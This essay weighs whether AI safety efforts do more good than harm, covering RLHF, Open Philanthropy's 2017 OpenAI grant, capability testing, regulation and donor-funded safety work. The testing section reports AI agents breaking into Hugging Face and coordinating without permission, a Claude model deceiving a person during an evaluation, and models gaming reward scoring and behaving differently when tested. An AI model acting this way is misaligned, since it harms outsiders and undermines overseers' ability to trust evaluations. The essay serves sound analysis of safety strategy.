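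The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano points out that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so if the whole history of AI moved forward by a week, the world would lose only a week of those few people's work. But if ChatGPT mostly brought more money into later development, the lost weeks come from the period just before dangerous systems exist, when Christiano expects people to do most of the effective safety work.

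Another commenter argued that RLHF research could not have done good. If other people would have developed the method anyway, the research made no difference, and if they would not have, it sped up AI. The first half of this argument ignores timing. If someone else would have developed RLHF two years later, its inventors deserve credit for the safety research it made possible in those two years and blame for the products.

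By November 2026, Christiano was far more alarmed. Speaking in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He means that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the problem is that RLHF rewards a model for a high score, whether or not the answer helps anyone, and models are learning to game the scoring. He told Patel in an interview that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

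The warning is consistent with his earlier defence. He had always expected the simple version to run into trouble, and one reason for building it was to give researchers real failures to study. But the warning makes the loss of those weeks look more serious. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately, and someone who values a pause that highly has more reason to regret past acceleration.

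Comparing models that differ only in whether they had RLHF would help to measure its commercial effect. Two OpenAI models from 2022 come close to this, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but they may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which was reportedly trained without RLHF and seemed too badly behaved to sell. That comparison relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

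The benefit depends on whether methods that build on RLHF can control much more capable systems. If they can, ten weeks was probably a small loss. Christiano accepted in 2023 that most of the supposed benefit doesn't exist if the whole approach is impractical. He now thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence.

### The OpenAI grant and the founding of AI companies

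In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another member oversaw safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

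In its explanation, Open Philanthropy clearly reasoned from a best case. It said it would generally invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It hoped to encourage alignment research at OpenAI, make such work more respectable, and be better able to respond to whatever happened.

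Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. But an important company can do more harm as well as more good, so the best case also required the partnership to make OpenAI safer. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy gave no probability that this would happen and did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development, though it said it could not convey all its thinking.

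Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such personal ties can make a partnership work better, but they also make it harder to judge the partnership impartially.

Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, and so drew money and attention away from groups working on the problem directly. Other critics worry more about speeding up AI progress. In a later online discussion, one said that even a 0.001% contribution to the race between AI companies could outweigh the good. A defender of the grant answered that making AI progress 0.001% faster would be an excellent trade if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment.

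The same defender thought the true acceleration was much larger and came from staff who had joined OpenAI because they cared about the long-term future. The defender estimated that these staff had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but still considered their presence good on balance because of their influence and safety work. Few of them owed their jobs to the grant, so the grant did not cause most of their effect, good or bad.

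Supporters also pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote to alignment, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had at the time. If OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, the rate one commenter gave for training runs, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total four years later.

Karnofsky said in an interview that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He does not accept that OpenAI has done more harm than good, and calls the question highly debatable. He also thinks that if OpenAI had not existed, a similar company without its interest in safety might have taken its place.

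People also dispute the overall effect of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Two philanthropists who fund AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in its first funding round. Tallinn argues that the founders would have raised the money anyway, and that he can give his profits to safety work, which needs more money if AI advances quickly. A critic replied that an investment from someone known for worrying about AI is also an endorsement, and makes it harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn accepted this as a real concern.

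The profits are now large. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders plan to give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), written before Anthropic's stock-market listing, traced the next wave of safety funding to two such listings. The money may pay for a lot of good work, but it also means safety funders lose money when AI companies' shares fall.

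Christiano has made a bet much like Karnofsky's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rises to the occasion. He adds that others should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

That standard would also help in judging the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. A list of decisions that Karnofsky changed, confirmed by people who disagreed with him at the time, would be much better evidence than anyone's overall impression. Records of other funding offers would show whether OpenAI needed the grant. Neither would show what a different leading company would have done.

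### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer systems. In the best case, a test reveals a danger early enough for the developer to fix the model or withhold it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them during evaluations, and described the impact as minimal. Field recounts another case from 2026, in which Claude deceived a real person who stood in its way during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

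These tests therefore caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent, and the people harmed had not agreed to take part. However, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the tests revealed that large groups of agents can coordinate without permission and that a model may deceive people to reach its goal. Without the tests, customers would probably have met the same behaviour later, when nobody was watching for it.

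Much of the direct harm came from giving agents access to the real world, and developers can change that access. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic, so they could miss behaviour that appears only when a model deals with real people and websites.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A good result may then mean only that the model recognised the test.

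Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that ordinary safeguards would stop half of them from causing a disaster. Without testing, there are 50 disasters. A test that catches 60 of the dangerous models lets 40 through. If developers keep their safeguards for the models that pass, there are 20 disasters. If they treat a pass as proof of safety and drop the safeguards, there are 40. If the test catches only 40 dangerous models and developers drop the safeguards, there are 60 disasters, more than with no test. A test that replaces safeguards helps only if it catches a larger share of dangerous models than the safeguards would have stopped.

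To find out which of these cases is closest to the truth, researchers could check whether developers relax their safeguards after a good result, and how often models that passed later caused the kind of incident the test was meant to detect. They would also need to count how many evaluations affected outsiders, since three well-known cases are not enough to estimate a rate.

The case for testing is currently stronger than the case against it, because the direct harms of testing so far seem much smaller than the disasters it is meant to prevent, and developers have a clear way to reduce those harms. But this judgement holds only if good test results don't make developers careless.

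### Regulation and public campaigns

A law that binds every AI company could slow dangerous work without putting careful companies at a disadvantage. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says he sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important role. In the best case, such a law would do a great deal of good, and campaigners have pursued it by warning the public as well as by lobbying.

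One response has been a political backlash. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks by senior US officials on effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding. President Trump also quickly rejected an international slowdown in AI development, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned loudly about the risks. An article in the *Stanford Review*, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), accuses effective altruists of planning a campaign for a slowdown through a network of charities, research groups and political committees. The account is hostile, so it is better evidence of the backlash than of what the campaigners did.

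Critics fear that such fights will make AI safety a partisan issue and destroy the common ground that was starting to form. Karnofsky, quoted in *Quotes*, says it is easier to polarise people in AI than in global health, because some coalition always wants the exact opposite of what a campaigner wants.

The available polling suggests the opposite. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the officials began their attacks. But one poll cannot show what caused the change. The Hugging Face break-in happened two months earlier and may have influenced opinion more than either side's campaign. Surveys that repeatedly question the same people and report Republicans and Democrats separately would be more informative. So would votes in legislatures, because a party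 can firmly oppose any law even when many people are worried.

A campaign can also achieve its goal and still do harm. In a discussion included in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains that having only a few AI companies would make them easier to regulate and help them coordinate, but would also put a very powerful technology in very few hands, which she says has usually gone badly in the past. In the same discussion, interviewer Rob Wiblin notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

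The next table shows why this range matters. Its example is a hypothetical law that cuts the chance of losing control by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad abuse of concentrated power.

| Chance of losing control without the law | Reduction from the law | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | +0.99 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | +0.9 points |
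| 10% | 1 point | 0 |
| 50% | 5 points | −4 points |

Two people could agree on everything the law would do and still disagree about whether the law was good. Polls and voting records cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on the size of a risk nobody has been able to measure.

Karnofsky thinks campaigners pay too much attention to regulation and too little to what individual companies do. His example is Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. A legal ban on factory farming would have done more good, but advocates found that a few protesters could persuade a company to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. He estimates that companies kept about 50% of these promises, perhaps more, and considers the campaign the most successful programme Open Philanthropy has had. He thinks people could also find cheap ways for AI companies to reduce risk, and says it would be a shame to ignore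 them "because you're going for the home run".

This is a direct criticism of best-case ranking, which would always put a good law above a modest change at one company. Wiblin doubted that public pressure would work on every AI company, since xAI was still operating and hiring after its chatbot produced antisemitic messages. Karnofsky agreed that some companies would be worse than others, but thought the result could still be much safer than if nobody tried. He was working at Anthropic by then, which fits his view.

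### When companies adjust their own safety work

An argument that safety advocates debated in 2026 applies to much of this work. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. The companies should therefore spend on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making their models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work for free, the companies need to do less.

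Suppose a company would spend $100 million on safety work to protect its business. If donors pay for $20 million of that work, the company can cut its own safety spending to $80 million. The total stays at $100 million, and the company has another $20 million to spend on capabilities.

The offset need not be complete. Let r be the amount that the company cuts from its own safety spending for each donated dollar, and assume that it spends the savings on capabilities. If a dollar of safety work does g units of good and a dollar of capabilities work does h units of harm, each donated dollar is worth

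(1 − r)g − rh

With r = 0.6, the donation does good on balance as long as h is less than two thirds of g. With r = 0.9, h has to be less than a ninth of g. So a project could reach its best case, with every company using its method, and still have almost no effect or even do harm.

The argument is most convincing for work that companies would soon do themselves, such as training current models not to take harmful actions. It is less convincing for work that they have little reason to pay for, such as ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty, or research that may help only with much more advanced systems. It is also less convincing for independent testing, because a company cannot fully replace an outsider's judgement with its own. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI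 could have paid for its own investigation, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust it.

Wei Dai argues in *Quotes* that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a model while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they cannot see. The argument depends on them waiting. If competition made them release the model anyway, solving the visible problem would make the model safer.

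Another version of the argument is that safety work that prevents small accidents might delay the laws that would prevent a large one. Visible accidents alarm the public and make companies and governments more careful, but as accidents become rarer, the alarm fades and eventually so does the care. The argument even includes the suggestion that companies should not yet use some methods for controlling AI systems, because systems that are still too weak to take over might cause accidents that serve as useful warnings.

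That conclusion is much riskier than the argument behind it. Nobody knows exactly when AI systems will become able to take over, so a company that waited could wait too long. Accidents also hurt people, and they might lead to a bad law or a partisan fight. The main evidence is a single case, the Hugging Face break-in, after which companies seem to have taken safety more seriously.

Nobody has measured r for AI safety. If companies published what they spend on each kind of safety work, researchers could see whether that spending falls when a donor starts to fund the same work. Until then, a funder can at least ask a company whether and when it plans to do the work itself.

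### What practitioners say about their own impact

Several people who have spent years on AI safety say they are unsure whether they have helped. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) opens by attributing to Karnofsky the view that there is a 49% chance he is making things worse. That figure paraphrases his statement that the more one learns, the closer the chance of doing good gets to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number. He thinks work with a narrower aim could have odds of 60 to 40. He also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

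Tallinn has written that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends many of his grants, regularly debates whether a project does good or harm. He could not recall having this doubt about any startup outside AI. He thinks this explains why many venture capitalists dismiss the risks of AI, since they are used to assuming that a successful company does good. Funders who adopt venture capital's methods may make the same assumption.

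Jesse Clifton ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He left because, as he explains in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether this work lowers or raises expected suffering. His doubts were more specific than reports of his departure suggest. He considered it plausible that the same was true of efforts to improve the world in general, but he expressed less confidence in that.

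Clifton moved to a part-time role at the centre and began to lead grantmaking on animal welfare at another organisation, though he was not sure that this work escaped the problem. The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. The new leaders took the arguments seriously but decided to continue the centre's work. One of the new leaders, Mia Taylor, left about six months later because she expected to have more impact on other priorities, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025). This does not imply that she thought the centre was doing harm.

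These statements are credible as reports of what people believe. It is awkward to tell donors and colleagues that one's life's work may have done harm, and Clifton gave up a job over it. The statements are much weaker evidence about the work itself. Practitioners rarely find out whether they made a catastrophe less likely, so they get little practice at estimating it. They would probably describe both a 45% and a 55% chance of doing good as about even, although the difference can determine whether the work is worth funding.

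The people quoted here are not independent of one another. Karnofsky and Christiano once shared a house, and Karnofsky and Tallinn both have ties to Anthropic. DiGiovanni, who quotes Karnofsky in *Quotes*, was on Clifton's research team. Similar statements from them may reflect one shared line of thought. Selection also skews the evidence in both directions, because people who decide their work is harmful tend to leave the field, while writers are more likely to quote a striking doubt than ordinary confidence.

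The split at the Center on Long-Term Risk is probably more informative than any of the individual statements. People who worked together and had access to the same research reached opposite conclusions, apparently because they disagreed about whether a best guess is good enough to act on, which more testimony would not resolve. Such doubts give a funder more reason to seek an independent review, but they are too imprecise to provide the probability for an expected-value calculation.
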